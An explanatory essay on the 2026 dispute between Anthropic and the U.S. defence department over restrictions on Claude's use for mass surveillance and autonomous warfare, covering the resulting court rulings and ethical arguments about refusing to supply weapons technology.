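American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms allowed the defence department to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms, because it couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do, or alter or shut down a model already in use.

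In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts contain a similar clause. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an email that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He said the company was drawing on its knowledge of how its models fail, not second-guessing the military's expertise. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

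Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the concerns understandable but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company three days. If it refused, he would exclude it as a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

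Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company. Anthropic was formally designated a supply-chain risk on 3 March.

Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war and that it wanted a role in approving operations. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had stated at a December meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a restriction. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Media reports in the court record identified the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan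 leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei had told the department before the ban that Anthropic did not object to that use.

A commander could reasonably object to having to call a supplier during a mission. The fear of sabotage had less evidence behind it, since the government conceded in the California case that Claude itself was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

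### Two courts

The department relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August the California district court ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. The court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it and had denied the company a fair process. The judge also said the department was free to choose another AI supplier.

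A month later, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for the government under the other law, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). That law covers the risk that someone will manipulate how a product works. The judges held, by two votes to one, that Anthropic did this by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, even if its intentions were "noble". They said their ruling was compatible with the California one because the law in the California case requires an "adversary". The two courts also saw the restrictions differently, since the California court had described the limits on the department's use as purely contractual.

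The courts also differed about the motive for the exclusion. When the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend it in April, the court said the impetus was Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses, whereas the California judge attributed the exclusion to the company's public criticism.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November the court had not announced a decision. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed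 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to agree to a rehearing because it has overturned rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Principle or present reliability?

Anthropic's stated objection to autonomous weapons was mainly that the technology was not yet reliable enough. Amodei wrote in his emails about what Claude could do at the time, and he said in his public statement of 26 February that some uses were beyond what "today's technology can safely and reliably do". This objection would no longer apply if the technology became good enough, so it does not match the position that these weapons are wrong in themselves.

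It comes closest to a provisional version of the human-decision position, in which people must decide as long as nobody can trust machines to. But someone who believes in a duty to use autonomous weapons could have sent the same emails, because that duty applies only when a machine does better than people.

Some of the company's statements went beyond reliability. It told the court that giving up limits it considered essential would "contradict our deeply held values". Those values concern what a developer should be willing to supply and don't imply that machine killing is always wrong. In an essay in January, Amodei had also called for firm limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". Better software would not remove that worry, since more reliable weapons would be more useful to a dictator. But the worry is about who commands the machines, not whether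 a machine may choose a target.

If the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets by itself, as its official said, Anthropic was forbidding something the department was not yet doing. The immediate disagreement was about who should decide on future uses. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the government's side, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a vendor creates uncertainty for military operations when it keeps control over lawful uses of a vital technology. The democratic argument for letting the government decide is that voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive. A war may also create needs that nobody foresaw when the lawyers wrote the contract.

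These are good reasons for the department not to depend on such a supplier, but they don't oblige the supplier to sell. Thayer himself accepts that a company may decline the government's business. As long as the department can buy elsewhere, a company that refuses does not control military policy.

### If someone else will do it

Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, its rival OpenAI announced a deal to provide AI to the department. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor, so his opinion is weak evidence that OpenAI was less careful. But if another company will supply the same customer, a refusal may achieve nothing or even make things worse.

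Suppose that human crews cause eight wrongful deaths in 100 attacks. A careful company's AI would cause ten if the army let it attack by itself, and a careless company's would cause 14 (all these numbers are invented). If the careful company refuses, there is a probability *r* that the army buys from the careless one. Otherwise it keeps using crews. The expected number of deaths after a refusal is

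14*r* + 8(1 − *r*) = 8 + 6*r*.

If the careful company supplies its AI, ten people die, so refusing saves lives only if *r* is below one third. If *r* is 90%, refusing leads to 13.4 expected deaths instead of ten. If the careful company's AI caused only five deaths, fewer than the crews would cause, refusing would lead to more deaths whatever *r* was.

This is a serious problem for a company that objects only because its product is unreliable, because its objection already rests on consequences. If it knows a worse product will replace its own, the same concern for the victims may be a reason to stay and make the weapon safer. But staying can do this only if the customer accepts conditions. The department had asked Anthropic to remove its conditions, so by staying the company might have lost the influence that would have justified staying.

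Those who think autonomous killing is wrong in itself have a more direct reply. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological warfare. A laboratory that works on such weapons offers him a job. If he refuses, the laboratory will hire a keener man who will advance the research faster. If only the consequences matter, George should probably accept. Williams thought this reasoning ignored an important point, that George is responsible for his own actions in a way that he isn't for the other man's.

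Most people would accept this reply if the job were torturing prisoners. But people killed by the keener man's weapon could complain that George had put his conscience before their lives.

Catholic moral theology distinguishes sharing a wrongdoer's aim from merely providing something he uses, which may be acceptable if the help is remote enough and the reason for it is good enough. A group of Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026) supported Anthropic in a brief in March. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that in October Catholic theologians told the full court that the company's position conformed with Catholic teaching. Anthropic allowed the department to use Claude in developing weapons, as RedState notes, but refused uses much closer to the killing.

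A refusal can also influence other suppliers, but the calculation omits this effect because it treats *r* as fixed. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. If engineers at rival companies object to the same work, the army may find it harder to replace a supplier that refuses, or may get a replacement with better safeguards.

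MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports a warning from seventeen former officials that no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could get it excluded. If they are right, the dispute may have made other suppliers less willing to refuse. A company could still do some good by publishing the tests its model failed, because the customer and any replacement supplier would then find it harder to say they didn't know about the danger.

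The argument that someone else will do it anyway applies differently to governments than to companies. If one company refuses to supply software, the same army may carry out the same attacks with another company's software. But if France refuses to let machines attack people, no other country takes over the French army's attacks. French forces will avoid the mistakes machines would make in those attacks, but they may be at a disadvantage against an enemy that has autonomous weapons, which is why states are tempted to deploy them.

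The United States once held back on its own, choosing not to field the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition because it feared unintended attacks. CNAS says that the weapon could search 62 square miles for missile launchers, and that a data link would have let people supervise it but would have added expense and new vulnerabilities. Work treats the decision as proof that the Pentagon will give up a promising weapon it considers too risky. Deveraux points out that autonomous weapons at the time also cost too much for the benefit they offered. Cheap drones and better AI have since made the benefit outweigh the cost, so a government that holds back today would give up much more.
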